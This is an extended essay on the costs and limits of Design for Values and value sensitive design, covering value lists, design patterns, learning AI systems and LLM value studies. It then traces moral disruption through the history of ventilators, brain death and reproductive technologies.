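Budgets also depend on how a company works. Many software teams use agile methods, which favour working software over extensive documentation and quick responses over detailed plans. Winkler thinks the planning and record-keeping in IEEE 7000 conflict with this, whereas VSD is easier to adapt. He quotes the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, who doubts that companies that value "efficiency, speed, and profit" will ever use such methods meaningfully. Even a willing team can lack authority, as in the telemedicine case, where the company's purpose was already fixed and its managers were reluctant to change it.

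This evidence consists mostly of case reports and the judgement of people who develop the methods. It still lacks good figures for how much time and money practitioners get for work on values.

### Benefits that nobody can yet measure

There is little evidence on whether the benefits of Design for Values justify its high cost. Van de Poel knows of few systematically evaluated projects and of no good way to validate that a design embeds the intended values. Winkler adds that nobody has developed the same software twice in parallel, once with such a method and once without, to compare the results.

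Validating that a design serves a value is harder than checking that it meets its requirements. An inspector can confirm that a health app deletes its data after 30 days, but this does not show that the app protects its users' privacy. Similarly, a battery cage could meet its space requirements exactly and still be bad for the hens, because the requirements were inadequate.

Without that evidence, no one can say when specifying values saves more money than it costs. The earlier calculation of the cost of delay assumed that designers already knew which protection to build, but here they are paying to find out. Let *q* be the probability that a product developed without this work will need a costly repair, *L* the cost of the repair, and *e* the share of such problems that the work prevents. Specification is financially worthwhile if *eqL* is greater than its cost, *s*.

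Suppose that specifying values takes 25 days and a late repair takes 500. If specification prevents half of the problems that require such repairs, it saves time overall when more than 10 per cent of products would otherwise need one. If it prevents only a tenth of them, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A company might estimate from its own history how often products need late repairs and how long those repairs take, but it cannot estimate what share of the problems specification prevents unless someone evaluates finished products.

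Advocates have evidence that the process changes what teams notice. Spiekermann and Winkler report that value-based engineering detected ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development approaches in three case studies. That is an impressive number of ideas, but the list may include many harms that would never happen, and a team still has to prevent the ones that matter.

In another reported case, two groups of students examined a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. The other group had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, and found that getting help quickly mattered most. This suggests that fieldwork is worth paying for. But because the groups differed in two ways, the comparison does not show whether the visit helped the second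 group or the list misled the first.

### Does early ethics save money?

Advocates can reply that neglecting values costs money too, because companies end up paying for repairs, lawsuits and products nobody wants. This is true in some cases. When the Netherlands abandoned its voting machines, the government and the manufacturer lost several million euros. Spiekermann and Winkler mention the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the Volkswagen scandal, both very expensive.

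Such cases show that ethical failures can be costly, but not that Design for Values would have prevented them. Even early work on values might not have given the Dutch an affordable voting machine that kept votes secret. Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat in emissions tests, so interviewing stakeholders would not have told the company anything it did not know.

Moerenhout and colleagues report that few older people have adopted smart home technology, and that concerns about privacy, ageism and loss of self-determination are among the reasons. Emergency pendants have long been available but often end up in a drawer because people fear looking frail in one. A manufacturer who had understood this might have sold a different device. However, novelty and technical problems also put people off, and nobody has measured how many more would use a device designed with careful attention to values.

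Famous failures are also a biased sample. To find out whether considering ethics early saves money, researchers would have to include the many products whose makers ignored ethics and lost no money as a result. A company pays for a harm only if people notice it, trace it to the company and have some way to make the company pay. The makers of the mapping software that erased wetlands faced little financial risk from harming the species that lived there, because those species could not seek compensation.

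Spiekermann and Winkler do not rely on the financial argument alone. They warn that investors must be ready to spend money for the good of stakeholders, and that not all investors will be. If the method reliably saved companies money, investors would need much less persuading. A better argument is that designers owe some protection to the people their products affect, whether or not it is profitable. The cost still matters, since days spent on one safeguard cannot be spent on another. But if a company cannot afford to find out whom its product will harm, it has reason to doubt whether it should release the product.

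### Small firms and poorer countries

According to IEEE's *standard model process addressing ethical concerns during system design*, the standard is relevant to organisations of all sizes and types. The burden is much heavier for small ones, though. In the cost model, the first application takes 65 days. That would be about 6 per cent of a year's working time for a company of five people who each work 220 days, and 0.06 per cent for a company of 500. The small company would also have to fill seven special roles with five people who already have other jobs.

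Sharing a conception across applications does not help a firm that makes only one product. A large company with 20 applications spends 27 days on each, so a strict duty to design for values could give it an advantage over smaller competitors. If a university or a public body published the conception, the small firm would need only the 25 days of specification. Public money could also pay for some of the specification, especially where most of the benefit goes to people other than the firm's customers.

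Jongsma and Jongepier report that researchers have rarely applied VSD in low- and middle-income countries, despite high hopes for digital health there. In the model, each country or community where people live differently may count as a new application. Local researchers may cost less than foreign ones, but the expected revenue is usually lower too, so a company has less reason to pay for the work.

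When a charity or a foreign donor pays instead, it may also gain a large say in which values count. In the vaccine project, the researchers chose to concentrate on respect and accountability from a longer list that included autonomy, trust and access. Jongsma and Jongepier warn that a team that does not study the local situation can miss less visible stakeholders and reinforce oppressive hierarchies. The people least able to pay for their own specification are then the most likely to get one that suits somebody else.

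## Reusing one value specification for many applications

Designers can reduce the work that Design for Values requires by reusing some of it across applications. They already do this with lists of values, programmes devoted to a single value, checklists and design patterns. Each saves time only if the new application resembles earlier ones in the relevant respects, and a team has to study the application to find out whether it does.

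### Lists of values

A ready-made list, such as Friedman's thirteen values, saves much of the early search for values and lets researchers who use it compare their results. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), for example, used Friedman's list to study what people thought of system prompts, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user types a message. Participants chose up to five of the thirteen values for each of three topics, explained their choices, and later rated all thirteen. The researchers did not have to run interviews first to find out which values to ask about. But the ratings cannot reveal a value missing from the list that participants would have put first.

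*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 37 studies that applied VSD to AI, gives some evidence of what Friedman's list misses. Safety came up in three of the four studies on transport, and transparency in four of the five on public services. Neither is on the list, although a team could treat safety as part of human welfare. Universal usability is on the list, but none of the 37 studies addressed it.

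Some gaps in a list of values appear only in a particular line of work. Participants in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) discussed the use of AI in research and kept returning to scientific integrity and the reliability of results, though they also mentioned general commitments such as sustainability. A team building software for scientists would find sustainability on Friedman's list but not research reliability.

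In 2012, the computer scientists Alan Borning and Michael Muller suggested one remedy, a separate list of values for each field. Researchers already use narrower values such as "teen privacy" and "traffic safety". These are more informative than "privacy" or "safety", but fewer projects can use them, and somebody has to write and update a list for every field.

Umbrello and van de Poel want designers of AI to combine a list with elicitation, so that they overlook neither the problems typical of AI nor those particular to their own product. If reading a list narrows what people look for, as perhaps happened to the students in the fashion shop, a team should talk to people first and then use the list to check for gaps.

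### One value at a time

Privacy by design and similar programmes save effort through specialisation. People who work on privacy for many products learn the law and the usual mistakes, and they can reuse tested mechanisms such as encryption and automatic deletion. However, they still have to choose a conception of privacy, and nobody in the programme is responsible for the other values at stake.

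The pandemic apps show what this can miss. A privacy team could protect the data in such an app, and installing it could be voluntary. But as Umbrello and van de Poel point out, an employer might then require staff to use the app, or a transport company might refuse passengers without it. People who wanted to keep their freedom of movement might switch off their phones to hide some of their contacts, which would make the app less effective at protecting health. The app could still pass a privacy review, because none of this requires a data leak.

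### Checklists

A checklist is cheap and good for catching things designers forget. The Dutch rules of 1997 did not mention recounts, and a checklist for voting equipment with the question "Can anyone recount the votes?" would have quickly exposed the omission.

Checklists are less useful when the team has to weigh one value against another. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) warn that checklists and numeric scales can constrain the reasoning they are meant to support. Their alternative is 24 cards for people designing AI products, with 14 covering values that a design could promote and 10 covering values that it has to protect. Designers put conflicting cards side by side while they consider a particular AI capability, such as forecasting. The first version of the cards had a seven-point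 rating slider, which the researchers later removed.

The first version of the toolkit was on its own website, and designers who liked the content were reluctant to leave their usual software to consult it. The researchers therefore moved the cards into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. In a survey of 30 designers and interviews with 12, designers found the toolkit clear and valuable. These opinions do not show how much work the toolkit saves or whether the resulting products are better.

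### Design patterns

A design pattern is a documented solution to a recurring problem. The architect Christopher Alexander introduced the idea in the 1960s, and software engineers adopted it in the 1990s. Because a pattern includes a solution, it can save the team technical work that a list of values would leave to them.

In *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) documented seven design patterns in existing social media that fit Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society. They interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who thought the patterns generally embodied the intended principles. After hearing their comments, the team narrowed the contexts in which it recommends each pattern.

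Detweiler and colleagues had earlier written value-based patterns for healthcare technology. They derived these patterns from conceptual analysis alone and, according to Conwill and colleagues, regarded them as proofs of concept, because a pattern is supposed to have proved itself over time. The social media patterns have at least been in use. But their original designers were probably trying to make the products easy to use, and so far the only evidence that the patterns also improve people's lives is the judgement of professionals.

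Whether a pattern works at all can depend on its context. For example, the requirement to hide people's names until after a decision is meant to prevent bias. It works well for a written exam, where the examiner marks the paper without knowing who wrote it and the mark doesn't change when the name is revealed.

Uber hid passengers' names in the same way until a driver accepted the ride, but the driver can still cancel after seeing the name. According to de Reuver and colleagues, drivers for Uber's competitor Lyft saw the name and photograph before accepting. A prejudiced Lyft driver could refuse at once, and the passenger could get another driver. A passenger whose Uber driver cancels has already spent time waiting and has to start again, so hiding the name can leave her worse off than showing it.

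The Boston experiment does not settle whether this happened, because it counted cancellations and Lyft drivers could discriminate without cancelling. The researchers suggested that companies could leave out personal information altogether, but recognised that drivers could still avoid certain neighbourhoods, and might do so more often.

The pattern of hiding names to prevent bias is still useful if its description states two conditions: the decision must be final before the name appears, and nothing else may identify the person. Exams that carry a computer-generated number instead of a name meet both, while Uber met neither. Checking these conditions takes much less time than working out from scratch how to prevent bias, but somebody who knows how drivers behave has to do it.

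### Platforms whose uses are still open

Checking such conditions is harder when nobody knows what people will use the product for. De Reuver and colleagues argue that this is normal for digital platforms, because platforms mediate between users who decide for themselves how to interact, and because outside developers can extend them without involving the owner. The makers of a phone's operating system, for example, cannot list the apps that people will write for it five years from now.

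De Reuver and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Under epistemic uncertainty, designers do not know which values a product will affect, but could find out through more research. Under ontological uncertainty, the answer does not exist yet, because it depends on what users and developers do later. They argue that VSD assumes designers face only epistemic uncertainty. If they are right, no test before release can verify that a platform embodies all the values at stake.

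Another round of interviews before launch will help if designers lack information. But if the uses are not yet settled, extra interviews soon stop helping, and the company should keep some of the budget for work after launch.

But platforms seem to differ from other products only in degree. People find new uses for cars and knives too, and a platform's owner can foresee kinds of use without foreseeing particular cases. eBay could have expected some users to offer things nobody should sell without predicting that one would advertise a spouse. A company cannot use ontological uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring a kind of misuse that any open marketplace attracts.

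Platforms also allow a useful division of labour. The owner of an operating system can build one mechanism that asks users before an app reads their location, and thousands of developers can then use it. Each developer still has to decide whether the app has a good reason to ask. Sharing the mechanism saves a lot of work, but a badly designed one does a lot of damage because every app that uses it has the same flaw. Users may also find it hard to leave, since a platform becomes more attractive as more people join it. De Reuver and colleagues mention people who dislike how Facebook handles privacy but stay because there are few competing networks.

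### AI systems that learn after release

De Reuver and colleagues thought their argument might also apply to machine learning, and van de Poel developed a related one for AI in 2020. On his account, a technology embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and, as a result, using it properly serves the value. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody human well-being, although its designers intended it to. An AI system that keeps learning can meet both conditions at release but later change so that it no longer serves the value, which van de Poel called "disembodying" the value. He suggested limiting what such a system can change about itself and keeping people in charge of monitoring and redesigning it.

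Umbrello and van de Poel illustrated the problem in 2021 with an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network to select tax returns for closer inspection. The designers remove ethnicity from the data to prevent bias, but postcodes can still indicate ethnicity. They remove postcodes too, but if the network learns from officials' past decisions, it can pick up the officials' prejudices. If it learns instead from which inspections uncovered fraud, it may still come to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by examining the network. One partial solution is to train the network for fairness as well as for catching fraud.

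They proposed three changes to VSD for AI. Designers would continue the process for as long as the system is in use. They would also separate values the system should promote, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, from values it must respect, treating the first as criteria to meet as far as possible and the second as limits the system may not cross. Finally, designers would use seven published principles for socially beneficial AI as ready-made norms, which form the middle level of the values hierarchy.

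The last change is another form of reuse. It saves more work than reusing a list of values because the team starts one level closer to the requirements, but a lot of work remains. Under the fairness principle, for example, designers should remove variables that are irrelevant to the outcome, along with their proxies, so somebody has to go through the variables for each system. A patient's age is relevant to many diagnoses, but it is doubtful that a citizen's age should affect her chance of a tax inspection.

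### Models with no single application

The makers of a chatbot that can discuss anything have no particular application for which to specify its values, even if they stop training it before release and it never drifts. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) was among the first papers to apply VSD to such systems. In one of its examples, a chatbot read out a newspaper article that said Santa Claus was definitely dead. This is harmless for most adults but upsetting for a small child, and the same chatbot may talk to both. Similarly, the reply "I agree with you!" is harmless unless it follows a hateful remark.

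Dinan and colleagues offered reusable safety tests for chatbots, which researchers could run early in development. They said the tests can reveal particular errors but never prove that there are none, and they wanted researchers to decide case by case whether to release a model.

The makers of a language model also have less direct control over its values than programmers have over those of traditional software. According to *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), programmers can encode a value in traditional software as a fixed rule, whereas language models pick up values from large amounts of text and express them only with some probability. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and found 3,307 different values in its replies. Some, such as transparency, appeared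 in all sorts of conversations, but many appeared only in particular contexts.

This variety could mean that a model adapts its values sensibly to the situation or that it is inconsistent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, tested which it is, using three values (honesty, autonomy and confidentiality) in four fields (medicine, law, finance and national security). The same value can require different conduct in different professions. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, but a lawyer may not knowingly mislead a court, even to protect a client.

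The researchers took the rules from 24 professional and regulatory documents, wrote 107 scenarios, and gave each scenario ten times to each of 12 models. On average, the models scored 95.9 per cent for recommending the action the profession's rules required. They gave the profession's own reasons much less often, in a share of answers that ranged from 25.6 per cent for the lowest model to 76.9 per cent for the highest. Many of the other answers appealed to a general principle.

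In a second experiment, the researchers changed how serious the consequences were while keeping the professional duty the same. The models' advice should therefore have stayed the same, but their average score was 93.7 per cent when the stakes were high and 83.4 per cent when they were low. One older model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 100 per cent on honesty in medicine at high stakes and 8.8 per cent at low stakes, because it tended not to disclose minor matters. On medical confidentiality, however, ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5 per cent at low stakes to 30 per cent at high stakes. The models seem to have become more likely to disclose information as the stakes rose, whether or not the rules called for it.

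Three language models graded the answers, and no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios. The high average hardly depended on which model did the grading, but the figures for professional reasons did.

These results weaken the case for specifying values afresh for every use of a general-purpose model. The models mostly recommended what each profession's rules require, without a separate design team for each one. But doctors and lawyers had already done that work, over generations of arguing about the rules and writing them down. The researchers could test the models only because these documents existed. The experiment gives no reason to expect similar results where nobody has written the rules.

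VSD researchers have been slow to take up such questions. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* reviews 37 studies published by the end of 2024, only one of which mentions generative AI. The review also found that researchers used much the same procedure for every kind of AI, from drones to chatbots. So they were reusing a method designed for 1990s technologies, largely without asking whether it still fitted.

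### Whether generative AI can do some of the work

If AI could do part of the value work for each application, reusing a value specification would matter less. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) observed and then interviewed 18 designers who had already used AI in their work. Each designer chose one value and had 20 minutes to devise an AI product, with the help of a generative AI tool, that would support designers three years in the future.

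The designers were better at recognising possible harms than at saying what it would mean to fulfil their chosen value. They also worried that assumptions built into the tool would end up in the product. For example, if a tool's suggestions tend to favour efficiency, a designer may adopt efficiency as a goal without noticing. A company that used the same tool for all its products might repeat the bias in all of them.

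The study was exploratory and did not follow the full VSD process. The designers consulted no stakeholders and chose a single value, so they avoided most of the conflicts that slow the work. All of them used AI, so the study cannot show whether it saved time or improved their concepts. The team that made the value cards, which includes two of the same researchers, deliberately kept AI out of the reflection. There is currently no good evidence that generative AI reduces the effort of value specification without making the results worse.

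### What teams can share

The work that depends least on the people around the product transfers best. Teams can share an analysis of what privacy means, software that deletes data on schedule, tests for known errors, and a list of problems that earlier teams overlooked. They should also share their failures. A team that knows why hiding names did not work at Uber can recognise another product with the same weakness, whereas a description of the technique alone would encourage the team to copy it.

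Each team still has to find out for itself whom its product affects, whether the conditions for a borrowed solution hold, and how people actually use the product. It also has to decide how much of one value to give up for another, because even a perfect pattern for privacy doesn't determine how much safety to give up for it. Suppose that borrowed patterns cut the specification in the cost model from 25 days to 15, and that checking whether they fit takes three. The team saves seven days but still has 18 days of local work.

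The amount of local work also depends on how many of the relevant rules other people have already settled. A team designing software for doctors can look up most of what confidentiality requires. But if a product creates a relationship that no profession or custom yet governs, the team cannot get the rules from a list, pattern or model, because nobody has worked them out yet.

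## How new technology unsettles moral norms

New technology can make it unclear what even a profession's long-established rules require. Doctors in 1950 had a clear duty to preserve life, but within a few years the mechanical ventilator had left some of them unsure what that duty meant for a particular patient.

Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, calls this moral disruption. In *Before Bioethics* (2013), he describes morally disruptive technologies as those that "undermine established moral norms or ethical codes". In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) takes him to mean cases where people lose their old norms and no new ones clearly emerge. So moral disruption need not end in any of the five types of value change.

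### What counts as moral disruption

Baker adapted the idea from business studies, where a disruptive innovation makes an established product or trade obsolete. The refrigerator, for example, ended ice deliveries. But as Lane points out in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* (2025), people who owned refrigerators knew they no longer needed ice. People could replace a moral practice just as smoothly. Lane imagines that laboratory-grown meat makes farming animals for food unnecessary, and that everyone recognizes this immediately. This would be a major change, but it would not disrupt anyone's morality, because people would have a new answer as soon as they gave up the old one.

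Moral disruption also differs from a moral dilemma. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, gives the example of a man who tells you that he is unfaithful to his wife. She then asks you where he has been. You know that you should keep a confidence and tell the truth, but you cannot do both. Nickel argues that someone in a dilemma can see both norms clearly. In a case of moral disruption, a person may not know what the norms are or whether they apply to her situation.

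Not every moral controversy about technology is a case of disruption. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) mention the software that car makers used to cheat in emissions tests. The cheating led to power struggles and widespread indignation, but hardly anyone wondered whether it was wrong, and people were indignant because they were sure which norm the companies had broken.

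When new technology unsettles moral norms, the uncertainty is about the norms, not about what will happen. A doctor in 1955 might have been quite sure that her patient would never wake up and still not have known what her duties to him were.

### The patient on the ventilator

Before ventilators, a patient whose brain had stopped working also stopped breathing, and his heart stopped within minutes. Doctors could treat the end of the heartbeat as death without asking whether it was the heart or the brain that mattered. A ventilator pumps air into the lungs, so the heart can keep beating after the brain has stopped working.

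According to *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014), engineers and doctors developed positive-pressure ventilation in 1950, and the first mass-produced machine followed in 1955. Ventilators helped people with polio, tetanus or gas poisoning survive until they could breathe on their own again. But the machines also kept the heart beating in patients who had little or no brain function and would never regain it.

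Baker quotes an oath in which New York physicians promised to do everything in their power for the benefit of the sick. They understood this as a duty to preserve life, but it was unclear whether these patients were still alive. Turning off the machine might be killing, letting someone die, or disconnecting equipment from a corpse, and the family did not know whether to start mourning.

In 1954 Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, examined a comatose patient with a massive brain haemorrhage. He later recalled that the question was "Is this patient alive or dead?" The patient had no reflexes, did not breathe unaided and showed no electrical activity in the brain. The doctors decided that he was dead, although his heart was still beating, and switched off the ventilator. Other doctors were less confident. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of such patients in 1955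 that "we had no language to describe them or rate them or anything", and called their examination chaotic.

In 1957 Bruno Haid, head of anaesthesia at a surgical clinic in Innsbruck, asked Pope Pius XII whether doctors must use a ventilator even in hopeless cases, and whether they may remove it before the heart stops. He also asked whether a deeply unconscious patient whose circulation depends on the machine is already dead.

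Nickel and colleagues report that the Pope left the definition of death to doctors, and that two American newspapers then drew opposite conclusions from his speech. One wrote that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such a patient alive, and the other wrote that they were allowed to stop. Nickel and colleagues see this as a sign of public confusion and think the Pope can hardly have meant to permit both.

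But the speech, *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica* (1957), permits doctors both to use a ventilator in a hopeless case and to remove it before the circulation stops. The Pope said that a doctor ordinarily has the right to use one but no duty to, because it goes beyond the ordinary means of preserving life. Each newspaper had apparently reported half of his answer. The only question he declined to answer was when such a patient is dead, though he said that if the doubt cannot be resolved, one should generally presume that the patient is alive.

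So the Pope had separated the question of when to stop treatment from the question of whether the patient was dead, which doctors often confused. A doctor could stop treatment without knowing whether the patient was dead, since it can be right to let a living patient die. Ten years later, many people still did not clearly distinguish the two questions, as the bioethicist Robert Veatch, then a graduate student at Harvard, recalls in *Would a Reasonable Person Now Accept the 1968 Harvard Brain Death Report?*

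### Transplants and the Harvard committee

Transplant surgeons could not avoid the question of when a person is dead. They accepted that nobody may take vital organs from a living person, but organs from a body with a beating heart were much more likely to work. At a 1966 Ciba Foundation symposium in London, the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre described five criteria he had used to declare patients dead before removing their organs. One was a flat electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Some colleagues admired his boldness and others found it ethically suspect. The participants disagreed about whether to redefine death and what its signs should be, and some warned against redefining it merely to make transplants easier.

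In September 1967 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, asked the dean of the medical school to take up the problem of "the hopelessly unconscious patient". Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant that December, and the dean set up a committee in January 1968. Its members included neurologists, a lawyer, a historian and Joseph Murray, the surgeon who had carried out the first successful kidney transplant.

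The committee settled on criteria much like Schwab's. The patient does not respond to anything, does not move or breathe unaided and has no reflexes, and a flat EEG confirms this where a machine is available. The members found it harder to agree on what to call a patient who met these criteria. Schwab, who had declared such a patient dead in 1954, now urged Beecher not to redefine death. Murray disagreed and replaced "irreversible coma" with "death" in his copy of the draft.

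The report, "A Definition of Irreversible Coma", appeared in August 1968 and described any organ that has permanently stopped working as "for all practical purposes dead". That is true of the organ, but a person whose kidneys have permanently failed is not dead. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that the committee needed to explain why the loss of one organ, the brain, is the death of the whole organism. Truog draws a similar distinction in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). The committee was confident that it could tell when a patient would never wake up, but it is less obvious that such a patient has died.

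Critics have also accused the committee of redefining death to obtain organs. De Georgia disagrees, because Schwab and others had started work on the problem in the early 1950s for different reasons. However, the report gave only practical reasons for changing the definition: the burden of caring for these patients, and the controversy that obsolete criteria could cause over obtaining organs. Doctors may have begun the inquiry for the sake of dying patients but come under pressure from transplantation by the time they finished it.

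### Disturbed routines

The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, who helped develop the techno-ethical scenario, explains such episodes by distinguishing morality from ethics. Following Dewey, he sees morality as routines that people normally follow without noticing. For example, something is wrong with a person who has to deliberate before deciding not to kill an annoying colleague. Ethics is the conscious discussion that starts when a routine stops working. In Swierstra's terms, technology turns "cold" morality into "hot" ethics, and the discussion may or may not produce a new routine.

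New technology can unsettle moral norms by changing what people know. When Swierstra was young, it was polite to offer a guest a cigarette. X-rays and statistics then showed the harm smoking does, and offering one became shocking. Technology can also change what people can do, and so what others may hold them responsible for. Once prospective parents can test an embryo for a serious disease, declining the test becomes a choice they may have to justify.

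Swierstra adds that norms depend partly on sanctions, such as the risk of pregnancy, which the contraceptive pill largely removed. He compares morality to a force field in which norms compete, and technology can change how strongly each norm pulls and on how many people. So he doesn't think the pill simply replaced one morality with another. Many Dutch people, for example, still live by the sexual norms of the 1950s.

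Nickel and colleagues raise three objections to explaining disruption by a change of routines:

1. Routines can change without disruption. In an imaginary world, people urge one another to be chaste one year, the pill arrives, and the next year they celebrate reproductive freedom. They have to break old habits, much like someone who moves to another country, but nobody is perplexed.
2. Disruption can occur without any change of routine. The mere possibility of a chip for choosing a child's characteristics might unsettle people so much that they cling to their existing values more fiercely.
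3. There may be no single change from one routine to another. With Google Glass, several ideas of privacy appeared side by side, and people could lack a common standard for settling disputes between them.

The first objection is convincing, and Swierstra's cigarette example illustrates it more realistically than the imaginary world does. Hosts had to drop a habit, but once they knew that smoking kills, they probably had little trouble working out what was polite.

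The other two seem less damaging. If people start debating whether parents may choose a child's characteristics, they have stopped taking their routine for granted, even if they still follow it. This fits Swierstra's account of how ethics begins. His force field already allows for several moralities at once. He also writes that the pace of technological change leads to moral uncertainty, and that people find it hard to trust one another when they don't know which norms apply. Nickel and colleagues develop this part of his theory more than they refute it.

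### Moral uncertainty and moral inquiry

On this account, disruption begins when a technology puts people in a situation where they do not know which values or norms to apply, or how to apply them. Philosophers usually use "moral uncertainty" more narrowly, to mean not knowing which moral theory is correct. The members of the Harvard committee were unsure whether to call a patient dead, not which moral theory to follow. "Dead" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes a case and has moral consequences, so doubt about whether the word applied also left the members unsure what to do.

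Such uncertainty is distressing, and people respond to it with moral inquiry of the kind Dewey described. In the ventilator case, this inquiry produced the concept of brain death. Moral inquiry succeeds only if others in the group accept the result. Its participants are looking for an answer they could share, whereas people in an ordinary controversy may only be defending fixed positions.

This explains why the ventilator was disruptive and the cheating software was not, but it does not explain every case. Nickel and colleagues suggest that social media may disrupt morality by preventing shared inquiry. People divide into groups that talk among themselves, and each group is quite sure of its own norms.

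In his earlier paper, Nickel speculates that people who find uncertainty unbearable may escape it by clinging to old norms or hastily adopting new ones, so what looks like a public quarrel may hide a great deal of doubt. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test. If both doubt and firm conviction can be signs of moral uncertainty, researchers need independent evidence, such as diaries or interviews, to tell whether people were uncertain.

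### Different questions for different people

A technology does not unsettle everyone in the same way. Nickel and colleagues call this differential disruption, and illustrate it with the home pregnancy test and the pill.

The home pregnancy test became available in the late 1970s. Some women were glad to learn of a pregnancy in private and decide what to do before telling anyone. But they had to buy the test in public, at a time when many health officials and magazines associated it with promiscuity, and some travelled to another town to avoid gossip. Doctors doubted whether women could carry out the test correctly, and it also called into question doctors' authority to say who was pregnant. One practitioner asked for legislation to limit the use of such "potentially dangerous kits". Other people were merely surprised. One man sniffed the positive test his wife gave him wrapped in a bow,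 and had no idea what it was.

When the pill became available, American students worried about whether casual sex was right, and staff at a Californian university discussed whether the campus health service should provide contraception. Some doctors argued that a drug taken for social reasons was not medical treatment. The history of white control over Black sexuality gave Black women reason to distrust birth control programmes, but they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

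In all three cases, the people who had to decide whether and how to use the technology were the first to be uncertain. Nickel and colleagues found that people further from those decisions mostly took political positions. A designer who follows only the public debate about a product will therefore learn about one or two large issues and may miss the questions that trouble its users.

### When the uncertainty begins and ends

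The most important finding for Design for Values concerns timing. Nickel and colleagues report that the historical record of moral uncertainty begins well after people develop and introduce a technology, with a gap of up to several years. The dates they and De Georgia give make it possible to check this:

| Technology | Introduction | Some early records of doubt or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Positive pressure from 1950; mass production from 1955 | Schwab's patient, 1954; Fisher's remarks, 1955; questions to the Pope, 1957 |
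| Contraceptive pill | American approval in 1960 | A British doctor's letter, 1962; American students and parents, 1965; the Californian campus, 1969 |
| Home pregnancy test | Late 1970s | The practitioner's letter, 1976; users' memories of the 1980s and 1990s |

The finding fits the pill best. Schwab raised the question four years after the new ventilators appeared but before anyone mass-produced them, although the profession as a whole took much longer to address it. The letter against home pregnancy tests seems to predate their wide availability, but its writer wanted restrictions and was not obviously uncertain.

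Historical records are also an imperfect guide, because people may be troubled for years before anyone writes about it. Nickel and colleagues chose their three cases partly because material on them was available, and all are medical.

Even so, one would expect a delay, because people usually become uncertain when they have to decide something, and nobody has had to decide anything about a new product before its release. If a manufacturer had interviewed doctors about ventilators in 1949, they would probably have talked about safety, cost and the polio patients they hoped to save. They could have imagined a patient with a beating heart and no brain function, but they had never had to decide whether to switch off such a patient's ventilator. A careful team could conduct every interview VSD recommends and find no sign of the uncertainty to come.

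Nickel and colleagues also found that records of uncertainty eventually stop, even where the public controversy continues. People may have answered the question for themselves, or the political dispute may have kept them from expressing doubt honestly.

Brain death fits this only partly. The norm has largely settled in practice, and according to *Death pluralism*, at least 83 countries have protocols for determining death by the state of the brain. But the protocols have sometimes differed. After 1976, British doctors looked only at the brainstem, so a patient with some electrical activity elsewhere in the brain could count as dead in Britain but not in the United States.

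In 2023 the philosopher Peter Singer and the bioethicist Charles Camosy argued in a commentary for Project Syndicate that there is no longer any consensus that brain death is death. They discussed Jahi McMath, an American girl who had her first period after doctors declared her brain dead. Most doctors know what to do with a patient who meets the criteria for brain death, but people still disagree about why doing it is right.

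### Whether moral uncertainty harms people

Designers might not need to worry about moral uncertainty if it only makes people uncomfortable for a few years while they work out better norms. Nickel considers two views. According to the Harm Account, moral uncertainty always harms the people who experience it. Someone who does not know her own obligations cannot reliably act well, and if she does not know other people's, she cannot tell what to expect of them or when to blame them. The harm lies in these effects rather than in the unpleasant feeling. For example, doctors did not know whether they could withdraw a ventilator, and families did not know by what standards to trust the doctors.

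Nickel raises two problems for the view that people are harmed when new technology makes them doubt moral norms. First, the norms that eventually emerged allow doctors to withdraw hopeless treatment and to perform transplants, which have saved many lives. If it was good to abandon the old norms, it seems odd to say that starting to doubt them harmed people. Second, a conscientious doctor ought to have been uncertain in such a new situation, and it is strange to count exercising a virtue as a harm.

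The Qualified Harm Account therefore makes exceptions for uncertainty that belongs to moral progress and for uncertainty that expresses virtuous deliberation. These exceptions also have problems. Whether the ventilator would lead to better norms depended on what people did with it later, and later events cannot retroactively remove an earlier harm. Nickel concludes that on this account uncertainty is often a harm at first and stops being one once it is settled that the change is for the best, which he admits is strange.

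The exception for virtue is doubtful too. Nickel imagines the family of a teenager who is on a ventilator after a motorcycle accident in 1975. They may deliberate carefully about whether to withdraw it, but nobody would say that the opportunity makes them better off. Similarly, someone forced into danger does not benefit from the chance to show courage.

Nickel does not choose between the accounts. Defenders of the Harm Account have a good answer to the objection from progress, because something can be bad for a person in one respect and still be part of a change for the better, as when a life-saving operation causes pain. In this case the benefits and burdens even fell on different people, since a stranger received the kidney and the family had to live with the doubt.

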